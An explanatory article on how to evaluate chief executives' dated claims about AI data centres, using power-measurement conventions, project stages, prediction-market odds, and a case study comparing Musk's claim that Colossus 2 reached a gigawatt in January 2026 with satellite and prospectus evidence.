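# Judging Chief Executives' Dates for AI Infrastructure, and What Prediction-Market Odds Say About Them

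## Basic terms: AI data centres, dated claims and prediction markets

An AI data centre houses, powers and cools large numbers of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Through 2025 and 2026, technology executives announced many such sites, usually with a size and a date. Some also gave dates for orbital data centres, which would run AI hardware on solar-powered satellites. Each announcement that gives a date contains a dated claim, a public statement that a described event will happen by a stated time.

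To decide how far to believe such a claim, readers can study the record of the speaker and of similar projects. They can also look at prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract's price can be read as the probability of the event it covers, which may differ from what the executive promised.

### What a site contains and how to measure it

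The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack for AI work holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), about as much as 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kW. Builders pack the chips this tightly so that data can pass quickly between them, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits.

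Chips packed closely together produce heat faster than air can remove it, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which flows outdoors. There a cooling tower evaporates part of the water, or a chiller draws outside air over refrigerant-filled coils. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, and rows of diesel generators provide backup power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the cooling units, generators and substation as the features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite photograph. The group's analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much computing equipment the buildings can hold.

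Companies state the size of a site in megawatts (MW, 1,000 kW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), which measure the rate at which it uses electricity. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Power is a better measure of size than the number of chips, because each generation of chips does more work than the last. The supply of electricity also limits where companies can build.

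"One gigawatt" can still mean the power drawn by the AI chips alone, by all the computing equipment (IT power), or by the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI calculates the ratios between these for Nvidia's current type of rack at peak operation. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, since it also holds ordinary processors and the links between chips. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and losses raise it by a further factor of about 1.4. The whole site therefore draws about 2.44 times the power of its AI chips (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4). The table applies these factors to the three readings of the phrase.

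| If "1 GW" refers to | AI chips alone | IT power | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole site's draw | 0.41 GW | 0.71 GW | 1 GW |
| IT power | 0.57 GW | 1 GW | 1.4 GW |
| the AI chips alone | 1 GW | 1.74 GW | 2.44 GW |

The last factor varies by builder. For very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI assumes that the whole site draws 1.2 times its IT power.

Outsiders can seldom measure these figures directly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle means a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. The estimate alone therefore cannot show whether the site has passed one gigawatt. It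 also describes capacity, the power that the equipment could draw, which a site may not use all the time.

### The stages of a project

A large site passes through seven stages on its way from a press release to its planned size.

1. Announced. A company names a place, a size and usually a date. Nothing physical need exist yet. Epoch AI leaves a planned site out of its database until construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion.
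2. Financed. Somebody has agreed to pay. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on buildings, land and utility works. A developer can therefore have the money for the buildings and still lack the larger sum for the chips.
3. Permitted. Local authorities have approved the plans. Diesel generators pollute the air, so most sites need an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number and capacity of the generators. Approved plans can still change. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to perhaps three or four.
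4. Under construction. Crews clear the land, put up the buildings and install the cooling units, all of which satellite images record. The largest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Work can also stop partway, as it did in January 2025 on the second phase of Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin.
5. Connected to power. The grid connection or the on-site plant can deliver electricity. This step has a queue of its own. In Virginia and Texas, power companies had so many requests that they charged millions of dollars merely to study whether the grid could take the load, as Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy* reported in June 2025. A finished building can stand idle while it waits.
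6. Operational. The site draws power and runs workloads, possibly at a small part of its planned size.
7. Full size. All the planned buildings are operational.

Real projects don't always follow this order. The Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later so that it could expand. Epoch AI adds that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. One part of a site can be running while crews are still clearing land for the next.

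The gap between the last two stages matters most to anyone reading an announcement, because it can exceed a year. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater's first phase would start in March 2026 and that the whole site would be running by September 2027. A year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. Someone who had heard that Fairwater opens in 2026 and someone who had heard 2028 could therefore both have had good information. Companies do not always spell out these stages when they announce a site, and Epoch AI names this as a source of confusion about how much capacity exists at any given time.

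An executive's date may refer to any of the seven stages. Suppose a chief executive says that the company "will have a gigawatt in Texas in 2027". Depending on the interpretation, the company could meet that claim with a signed agreement for a gigawatt of grid power, a first building open on a site planned for a gigawatt, or a gigawatt of chips running. These differ enormously in cost, difficulty and likely date. To check the claim, a reader has to fix the site, the stage, the amount of power and where to measure it, and the last day on which the event would still count. If the executive left any of these open, the reader has to state which interpretation they are testing before looking at the outcome, because otherwise almost any result can pass for success or failure.

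### How a prediction-market contract pays

A contract on a prediction market has two sides, Yes and No. In an invented contract on whether a certain site will be operational by 31 December 2027, Yes costs 25 cents. If the site is operational by the deadline, a buyer of Yes receives $1, a gain of 75 cents. If it is not, the buyer receives nothing and loses the 25 cents.

Kalshi's *How are prices determined* explains that each buyer of Yes on the exchange is matched with a buyer of No, and that their payments must add up to $1. If Yes costs 25 cents, the buyer of No pays 75 cents. That buyer collects $1 if the site misses the deadline, a gain of 25 cents, and loses the 75 cents if the site meets it. Apart from the exchange's fees, one trader gains what the other loses.

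Price is linked to probability because a buyer breaks even on average when the two are equal. If the true chance of Yes is *p*, someone who buys Yes at 25 cents gains on average *p* × $1 − $0.25 per contract, which is zero when *p* is 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 15 cents and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 10% has a reason to buy No, which pushes the price of Yes down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and exchanges present it as the market's estimate of the chance.

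Traders can sell before the outcome is known. A buyer at 25 cents who sells at 40 cents a month later gains 15 cents, whatever happens to the site, so many trades are bets on where the price will go next. The displayed odds can also differ from the price a buyer would pay. The exchange Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. With offers at 34 and 40 cents, it shows 37%, although a buyer would have to pay 40 cents. When the two offers are more than ten cents apart, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade, which may be old if there has been little trading.

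### Who decides the outcome

Kalshi and Polymarket are the exchanges whose odds appear most in later sections. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts in the US. According to *Prediction Markets*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, Polymarket's largest exchange is offshore and outside effective CFTC supervision, but the company also owns a smaller American exchange with CFTC approval.

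Every contract has settlement rules that set out what counts as Yes, by when, and who decides. After a Kalshi contract expires, Kalshi's staff apply the rules to information from a source named in the contract, according to the company's *Market Outcomes*. On Polymarket's offshore exchange, anyone may propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. An objector puts up an equal bond, which starts a second round. If somebody disputes the second proposal too, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome. Polymarket expects a disputed case to take four to six days. On the company's American exchange, its own markets team determines outcomes, according to InGame, a gambling news site.

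Metaculus works differently, although news reports often quote its numbers beside market odds. Its users enter probabilities without buying or staking anything, and the site combines these into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market. Metaculus administrators decide how each question came out, and users receive scores for accuracy. Cash prizes are awarded for tournaments, which cover a set of questions, rather than for individual questions. A forecaster who thinks the crowd is wrong can improve a score by saying so, while a trader in the same position can make money, and more money with a larger bet. Administrators can also void a question when the facts stay unclear or an assumption behind it fails, which Metaculus defends as fairer to forecasters who read the wording in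 different ways.

### When odds bear on an executive's claim

In a Federal Register (2026) notice seeking comments on possible new rules, the CFTC wrote that prediction markets "function as information aggregation vehicles", because prices reflect the combined beliefs of the people who trade. If that holds, a reader could look up the odds instead of checking an executive's record. This is reliable only if a contract on the claim exists, its wording covers the same event, informed people trade it, and its price can be read as a probability.

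The most basic of these conditions is that a market exists. Exchanges supervised by the CFTC listed about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020. In 2025 they filed for about 1,600, and one filing can cover a whole series of markets. Most of the trading is in sports, which made up roughly 87% of Kalshi's volume as of February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The opening date of a particular data-centre building in Texas may not have a market.

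When a contract exists, it may cover a different project stage, measure of power or deadline from the executive's claim. Polymarket warns users that a market's title only describes the question and that the rules define how it resolves. A related contract can still put an upper limit on the probability of the executive's claim. For example, a site cannot reach full size before it starts operating, so the chance of full size by a given day can be no higher than the chance of first operation by that day.

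Informed traders can add information to the price that the announcement lacks. Contractors, utility engineers and the company's own staff know whether a substation is late. If none of them trades, and nobody else has looked at the permits or satellite images, the price may rest mainly on news coverage, which may itself rest on the executive's statement. The odds would then provide no independent evidence about the claim.

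Even when traders are well informed, a contract's price in cents cannot be read directly as a percentage probability. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices are informative and become more accurate as a market nears its close. They also found a favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes tend to be priced too high and likely ones too low. A contract on a very ambitious deadline may well trade at a few cents, and at that price the bias makes the executive's date look more likely than it is.

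## What counts as finished: the claim that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt

A reader can compare an executive's statement with a track record or a market price only if the statement could turn out to be false. A checkable claim includes an event at a named site, a unit such as megawatts of IT power, a threshold, a final date, and a source that could show whether the event happened, preferably one the speaker does not control.

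Executives often leave out part of what is needed to check a forecast. On 22 July 2025 Elon Musk posted on X that the first batch of 550,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, a data centre xAI was building in Memphis, Tennessee, would "start going online in a few weeks" (reprinted in LatestLY, 2025). The post gives an event and a rough date but no threshold, so a single working rack would count as a start. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated timeline of the site, shows about 110,000 chips running by 19 October, thirteen weeks after the post. Musk could still say that the first racks went online in August, and no outsider could prove him wrong.

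### The post of 17 January 2026

xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025, next to an existing warehouse of a million square feet. In May, Benzinga's *Elon Musk Touts xAI's Colossus 2 As First Gigawatt AI Supercluster* reported his prediction that it would be the first training cluster of that size. A training cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work together on one AI model.

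On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and forecast "Upgrades to 1.5GW in April", as quoted by the hardware news site 3DTested. He was claiming that a gigawatt was already running, but he did not say whether he meant IT power, the whole site's draw or something else, and he cited no record that could settle the question.

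The table compares that post with Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. The last column shows those estimates multiplied by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and electrical losses.

| Date | State of the site | IT power | Whole site, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | First 110,000 chips running | 239 MW | 330 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | More cooling under construction | 239 MW | 330 MW |
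| 6 April 2026 | Another 110,000 chips running | 490 MW | 690 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 more chips running | 946 MW | 1,320 MW |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | 2,140 MW |

On these figures Colossus 2 had about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power four days before Musk's post.

### How outsiders measure a site

Epoch AI infers a site's power from company disclosures, satellite images and permits. Low-resolution images arrive roughly every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones are sporadic. The group had five sharp images of Colossus 2 by August 2026.

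Cooling units matter most in these estimates. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site cannot run more chips than it can cool. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on 22 August 2025. It estimated their combined cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW per chiller, which would serve around 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also estimated 200 MW.

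The power supply provides another check. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found no substation or turbines in their picture of the Memphis building. The electricity came from across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had bought a disused Duke Energy power plant. They counted seven 35 MW gas turbines operating there, 245 MW in all. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents turbines to xAI, expected to have more than 1.1 GW fully operating for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. About 240 MW of Solaris' turbines stood at Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site. Anyone who read that schedule in September 2025 had a reason to doubt that Colossus 2 would reach 1.5 GW in April 2026, although xAI could also rent turbines elsewhere.

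Permits are useful evidence where regulators require them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* draws on a gas-turbine permit from July 2025, an environmental group's appeal against a gas permit and a disclosure by the electricity provider. At Southaven, Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, so outsiders had to rely more on pictures.

All of these methods can go wrong. A cooling unit's capacity depends on its fan speed, and manufacturers' specifications allow the true figure to be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate. In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the real cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it could compare them with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips, the figures differed by a factor of 1.5 or less.

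The January claim falls short even with the widest of these margins. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported after Musk's post that satellite imagery suggested only 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2. Doubling that gives 700 MW, which is still below the claimed one gigawatt.

Epoch AI's dates are also approximate. Unless it has better evidence, the group assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after crews finish the roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. A site may pass a threshold some weeks before a clear image or filing shows it.

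### The prospectus as a check

In 2026 outsiders gained a better source. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and then prepared to sell shares to the public. That required a prospectus, a document that a company files with the US securities regulator. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, lists what the company had brought online at Colossus 2:

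- about 110,000 GB200 chips, with approximately 210 MW of "compute power";
- then 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips, with 220 MW.

It expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 more GB300 chips and over 400 MW.

Epoch AI believes that "compute power" here means the power of the servers that hold the chips. Its figures for IT power fit that reading exactly: 210, 430 and 830 MW become 239, 490 and 946 MW after adding 14% for network switches and other equipment. The estimates for January and April therefore agree with the company's own numbers, and the satellite images mainly supply the dates. The conclusion that Colossus 2 was well short of a gigawatt in January doesn't depend on counting fans in those images.

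The June estimate is less certain, because at the start of that month SpaceX still described the next phase as something it expected. Epoch AI concluded that the phase was running by 15 June because the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power plant about 900 MW. Both figures are somewhat below the 946 MW in Epoch AI's timeline.

Another uncertainty favours Musk. SpaceX says it brought the GB300 chips online in 64 days, following the initial cluster. If the count started when the GB200 chips began running, around 19 October, the GB300 chips were running by about 22 December. The site would then have had 490 MW of IT power in January, about twice Epoch AI's figure of 239 MW for the day of the post but still less than half a gigawatt.

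SpaceX also wrote in the prospectus that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". Musk had announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 alone four and a half months earlier.

### How late each part was

The length of the delay depends on the unit used. The table compares both halves of the post with five readings and treats 17 January 2026 as the due date for 1 GW and 30 April as the due date for 1.5 GW.

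| Reading | Level on 17 January | 1 GW | 1.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power of Colossus 2 | about 240 MW | at least 5 months late | about 10 months late, if the projection holds |
| Whole-site power of Colossus 2 | about 330 MW | 11 weeks to 5 months late | at least 6 weeks late |
| Installed cooling at Colossus 2 | about 350 MW | at least 5 months late | more than 10 months late |
| Chips running at Colossus 2 | 110,000 of about 500,000 | at least 5 months late | more than 10 months late |
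| Whole-site power of both Colossus sites | about 810 MW | at most 11 weeks late | at most 6 weeks late |

The cooling row is the least favorable to Musk's forecast. Epoch AI expects the finished site to have about 1,390 MW of cooling in February 2027, which would support 1.5 GW of IT power only with extra mobile coolers.

The prospectus implies about 2 kW of server power per chip (220 MW divided by 110,000), so a gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips. The row counts running chips because SpaceX gives no delivery dates in its account of the clusters. Counting delivered chips could give a shorter delay, since chips may have been on site for weeks before they ran.

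The row for both sites is the most generous to the claim, and it has some support in SpaceX's prospectus. The prospectus defines Colossus 2 as "part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", which suggests that the cluster is larger than the one site. If the GB300 chips were running by late December, the two sites together drew about 1,160 MW in January, and the claim of a gigawatt was true on this count. However, Epoch AI's image from 13 January shows the new cooling arrays still unfinished, and 350 MW of cooling is too little for 490 MW of computing equipment. Musk's post was also about Colossus 2 alone.

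Musk's post appears to describe the power Colossus 2 had at the time, not the power it was designed for. His next sentence said the site would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April, which implies that it already had a lower level of power to upgrade from. Teslarati, a news site that covers Musk's companies, understood the post that way at the time, reporting that the supercomputer in its current form already exceeded a city's peak demand. The post could still be defended as a description of the design, because SpaceX's prospectus uses "gigawatt-scale" for facilities "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more". A site can meet that definition before it draws any power, so no measurement in January could have contradicted the claim if "gigawatt" was meant in that sense.

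Later figures suggest that Colossus 2 has since passed a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Its estimate for the site rose from 1,112,000 in August 2026 to 1,475,000 in the version of 27 November. If power per unit of computing stayed the same, that implies about 1,250 MW.

SpaceX's reported company-wide capacity grew by a similar amount, from 1.4 GW in the second-quarter report, according to The Decoder, to 1.7 GW on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). The September figure is "nameplate" capacity, the maximum for which the equipment is rated. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's November ranking, which put Amazon's New Carlisle site first with about 1,037 MW. The month in which Colossus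 2 reached one gigawatt is therefore uncertain.

Musk made another incomplete claim on 29 November 2026, when he posted that Colossus 2 was being connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power utility, for almost 1 GW more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that TVA had not given a figure in megawatts, a date or a line, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. By 1 December the site was drawing power from the grid, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). That confirms the connection, but the amount still needs a source other than Musk. Grid power can also replace the output of gas turbines, in which case a gigawatt of new supply would not mean a gigawatt of new computing.

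### Whether another site got there first

Musk also claimed to be first, and SpaceX repeats this in the prospectus, listing the first gigawatt-scale training cluster among its milestones for 2026. When Musk posted in January, Colossus 2 had not yet reached a gigawatt, but Epoch AI still projected that it would do so before Amazon's and OpenAI's sites. The claim could therefore have been wrong about the date and still have turned out right about the order.

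It is difficult to establish whether Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's chart of the race uses total site power, and on that measure Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt between early April and mid-June 2026. On IT power it was just short in June, and by November New Carlisle had passed one gigawatt too. Epoch AI's cooling estimates can differ from other evidence by a factor of up to 1.5, so they are too imprecise to show which of two sites crossed first when they did so within a few months of each other.

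The answer also depends on which sites count. Epoch AI's dataset for the chart covers only some American facilities. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues treated Google separately when they ranked the largest clusters, because Google trains models across several data centres. SpaceX can add Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 only if linked buildings in different places count as one cluster, and in that case Google's linked sites belong in the comparison too.

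### A late date and a fast build

Under most of these readings, Musk's dates were off by months, yet xAI built the site very quickly, as it had Colossus 1. In September, Fortune (2024) quoted Musk as saying that xAI had finished that earlier site, with its 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and the full 100,000 chips to 2 September, a span of 131 days, so his claim was close to right.

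BigDATAwire (2025) reported that training began 19 days after the hardware was installed, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the usual time for such projects at around four years. SpaceX's prospectus gives a shorter benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on empty land. xAI saved some of that time by starting with existing buildings, such as the former Electrolux factory that houses Colossus 1.

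The early work on Colossus 2 was just as fast. The site had 200 MW of cooling less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build as much. By Epoch AI's timeline, the site went from cleared land to 946 MW of IT power in under 16 months. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026) that SpaceX may be the fastest data-centre builder in the world.

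Claims about speed need the same five parts as claims about size, above all a starting point. SpaceX says it brought the first chips at Colossus 2 online in 91 days. Using its images, Epoch AI counts 233 days from the first land clearing to the date by which it thinks those chips were running. Both figures can be correct if SpaceX started counting later, for example when crews began to fit out the building, but only the longer one can be compared with a benchmark that starts from empty land.

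Missing the date by a few months matters little to someone judging whether xAI can build at this scale. It matters more to a customer who had planned around 1.5 GW of IT power in April 2026, when about a third of that was available.

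## Target, forecast or commitment: what a chief executive's date means

A customer who had planned on Colossus 2 having 1.5 GW in April 2026 would have mistaken Musk's post for a commitment. Musk had promised nothing, and he had no obligation to anyone when the month passed.

A target is a date to aim for, and it can be useful even if the speaker thinks it unlikely. A forecast is a date the speaker thinks likely. A commitment is a date the speaker is bound to, so that missing it means losing something definite, such as money, a licence or a customer. An executive who says "we'll be running by the end of 2027" could mean any of these, and the chance of meeting the date could be 10% if it is a target and 90% if it is a commitment.

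### Telling them apart

A chief executive's wording is weak evidence of whether a date is a target, a forecast or a commitment. "We aim" suggests a target, "we expect" a forecast and "we will deliver" a commitment, but companies do not use the words so carefully. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX included "target", "goal", "expect", "will" and "commit" in a single list of words that may mark a forward-looking statement, and added that such statements are not assurances of future performance. It is more useful to check whether the speaker gave a latest possible date. "As early as 2028" gives only the earliest one, so a launch in 2031 would not prove it wrong.

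A company may give its engineers the most ambitious date, investors a hopeful one and regulators a cautious one, so a reader who finds only one of these dates knows only what the company wanted that audience to hear.

The best test of a commitment is who would pay a penalty for a missed date, how much they would pay, and whether the contract excuses the most likely causes of delay. A builder whose contract excuses late grid connections, for example, has not committed to a date that depends on the grid.

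Money already spent is also evidence of commitment, provided that it would be wasted if the project failed. SpaceX spent about $3.0 billion in 2025 on developing Starship, the large reusable rocket on which its plans for data centres in orbit depend. But Starship is also meant to launch the company's next internet satellites, so that spending is weak evidence of commitment to the data centres. SpaceX also plans a chip factory called Terafab to supply them, but it has disclosed that its partners, Tesla and Intel, have no obligation to stay in the project. By contrast, its multi-year contracts with cloud providers are commitments, because it can't cancel them and must pay whether or not it uses the computing.

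### SpaceX's dates for data centres in orbit

SpaceX's orbital data centres are a hard case, because the company and its chief executive gave several dates for them in eight months of 2026. In order, they were:

- In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.
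- On 5 February, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 36 months, and probably closer to 30, "the most economically compelling place to put AI will be space". Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, also reported his prediction for five years ahead: SpaceX would launch more AI capacity every year than the total then on Earth.
- On 20 May, the company filed SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus. Ehsan (2026), in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*, quotes it as putting deployment "as early as 2028". The amended version that SpaceX filed on 1 June gives the same date in three places.
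- On 8 June, SpaceX published a video in which Musk and an engineer set out a plan for about 1 GW by the end of 2027. It would reach 10 GW about two and a half years after the video and 100 GW a year later, according to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *史上最大IPO前夜，马斯克把自己的太空算力蓝图公开了* (2026).
- In the same week, news reached the press that SpaceX executives had told investors to expect a first demonstration by the end of 2027. 东方财富网's *史诗级IPO前再释利好！SpaceX据称拟明年底前启动轨道AI计算测试* (2026) attributes this to two people who attended the meetings.
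- On 24 August, Musk posted that SpaceX and Nvidia had designed a system for "launch to orbit in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028".

These dates refer to at least four events: a first test, the start of deployment, a gigawatt of capacity, and the point at which space becomes the cheapest place for AI. Musk's February forecast was that the last of these would happen between August 2028 and February 2029. He did not say whose costs he would compare or by what measure, so the forecast would be hard to settle even in 2029.

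Musk's August schedule and the prospectus may be much less than a year apart, though Ehsan argues the gap is at least that long. A first satellite in December 2027 and the first deployment in January 2028 would satisfy both, since one test satellite need not count as deployment. If "deploying" includes that satellite, the two conflict, but possibly by only a few weeks.

The gap between June and August is larger. Insider Monkey's *Musk Moves Up SpaceX (SPCX)'s Orbital Data Center Timeline, Again* treats the August post as an acceleration, which it was compared with the prospectus. But the first satellite would carry a system that uses 175 kW on average, and a gigawatt would take about 5,700 such satellites. If Musk meant in June that a gigawatt would be in orbit by the end of 2027, then in August he cut the plan for that date to a tiny fraction of its size.

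凤凰网 gives Musk's gigawatt in one place as a yearly amount and in another as the total scale reached. It could also refer to factory capacity. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reports that Musk expected the plant that would make the solar panels to reach meaningful output by the end of 2027. These accounts don't make clear whether the gigawatt would be the total in orbit, the amount launched each year or the amount manufactured each year.

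The prospectus also contains warnings that the public statements lack. SpaceX wrote that its plans for orbital computing at scale, a lunar economy, and travel to Mars involve "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist", and that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine". The first warning covers several projects, so it does not establish that orbital data centres in particular need technology nobody has invented. Musk told viewers a week later that orbital data centres did not, because Starlink, the company's internet satellites, already used most of what was needed.

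An April draft of the prospectus contained a milder warning. It referred to "unproven technologies" without the phrase about technologies that do not exist, according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The article also points out that such warnings both inform investors and protect the company from later lawsuits. They are no more neutral forecasts than Musk's posts are. CNA's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026) reported that elsewhere in its offering documents, SpaceX claimed to have a "commercially viable path to building orbital AI compute at scale".

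None of these dates is a commitment. "As early as 2028" is a forecast of the earliest possible start, and the dates from June and August read as targets. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, normally holds the owner of a satellite network like the one SpaceX plans to a schedule, with half the network to be launched within six years and the rest within nine. Most licensees must also post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million. SpaceX asked for an exemption from both requirements when it applied on 30 January to launch up to a million satellites, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

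SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026) gives a technical reason for the request. The deadlines exist to stop companies from holding frequencies they do not use. These satellites would communicate mainly by laser, use radio only as a backup, and claim no protection from interference, so they would not keep competitors out. The FCC had proposed exempting systems of this kind. The request is therefore poor evidence that SpaceX expected to be late. The same document calls the project's benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative", but SpaceX did not want to be bound to a schedule for them.

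### Why dates lean early

Sincere planners also give early dates. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after many similar projects have run late. They attributed it to planners adding up the time for each step of their own project and rarely asking how long comparable projects took. The list of steps leaves out most of what will go wrong, because each problem seems unlikely on its own.

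In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days. A data centre has professional schedulers, unlike a small project such as a thesis with one worker, but it also has many more steps that can hold up the rest.

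Executives are also too sure of their estimates. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, draws on more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns collected from senior financial executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true return, but only 36% of the ranges did. They were similarly overconfident in forecasts for their own companies. That their ranges were too narrow does not by itself show that dates lean early. But a construction project can finish only a little ahead of a tight schedule and can run years behind it, so most of the surprises a planner fails to allow for will be delays.

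Some early dates are deliberate. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what a listener can learn from a speaker who has private knowledge, wants something different from the listener, and loses nothing by speaking. Economists call such statements cheap talk. They showed that some information can still get through, but less as the two sides' interests diverge.

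In a version of their standard example, a site is equally likely to open at any point in the next 24 months, and only the chief executive knows when. The executive wants investors to act as though it will open three months sooner than it really will, and the investors know this. If investors believed exact dates, the executive would always name a date three months too early, so they cannot take exact dates at face value. The most they can learn is whether the site will open in the first 18 months or the last six. If the executive wants them to act as though it will open six or more months sooner, they can learn nothing from what the executive says.

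In this example, the "early" message covers 18 months and the "late" message only six. Investors therefore learn more from an admission of delay than from an optimistic date, because the executive had a reason to avoid admitting the delay.

Executives have reasons to announce dates early to staff, investors and suppliers. Staff may work faster towards a near date. Investors may pay more for shares if revenue seems close, and SpaceX released its June video while it was trying to raise about $75 billion in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. TechSpot called the satellite's unveiling "as much an IPO pitch as a technical roadmap". SpaceX also buys its AI chips without long-term contracts and has warned that suppliers could favour other customers, so it benefits if suppliers believe that its project is about to start.

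If a speaker is sincere but biased, a reader can correct the date by adding the usual delay. That correction doesn't work if the speaker would have given the same date whatever the true schedule was, because the date then carries no information about the schedule.

### Whether ambitious dates speed up work

Defenders of ambitious dates argue that a team given 18 months that finishes in 24 has beaten a team that was given 36 and used them all. Research on goals supports part of this. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's review of 35 years of studies, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), found that specific, difficult goals led to better performance than telling people to do their best, as long as people accepted the goal and were able to reach it.

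The evidence is weaker for long projects. In *Finishing on Time* (2010), Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Griffin led some participants to predict earlier completion than others and then recorded when they finished. Earlier predictions led to earlier completion of tasks done in one sitting, but made little difference to when people finished tasks spread over several sessions, because the effect faded as the work went on. Building a data centre is much more like a task spread over several sessions, although a manager who enforces a deadline every day may do better than a person who only predicted a finish date.

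xAI's late but fast building at Memphis fits the defence, but it doesn't show that Musk's dates caused the speed. The existing buildings, rented gas turbines and heavy spending could explain much of it.

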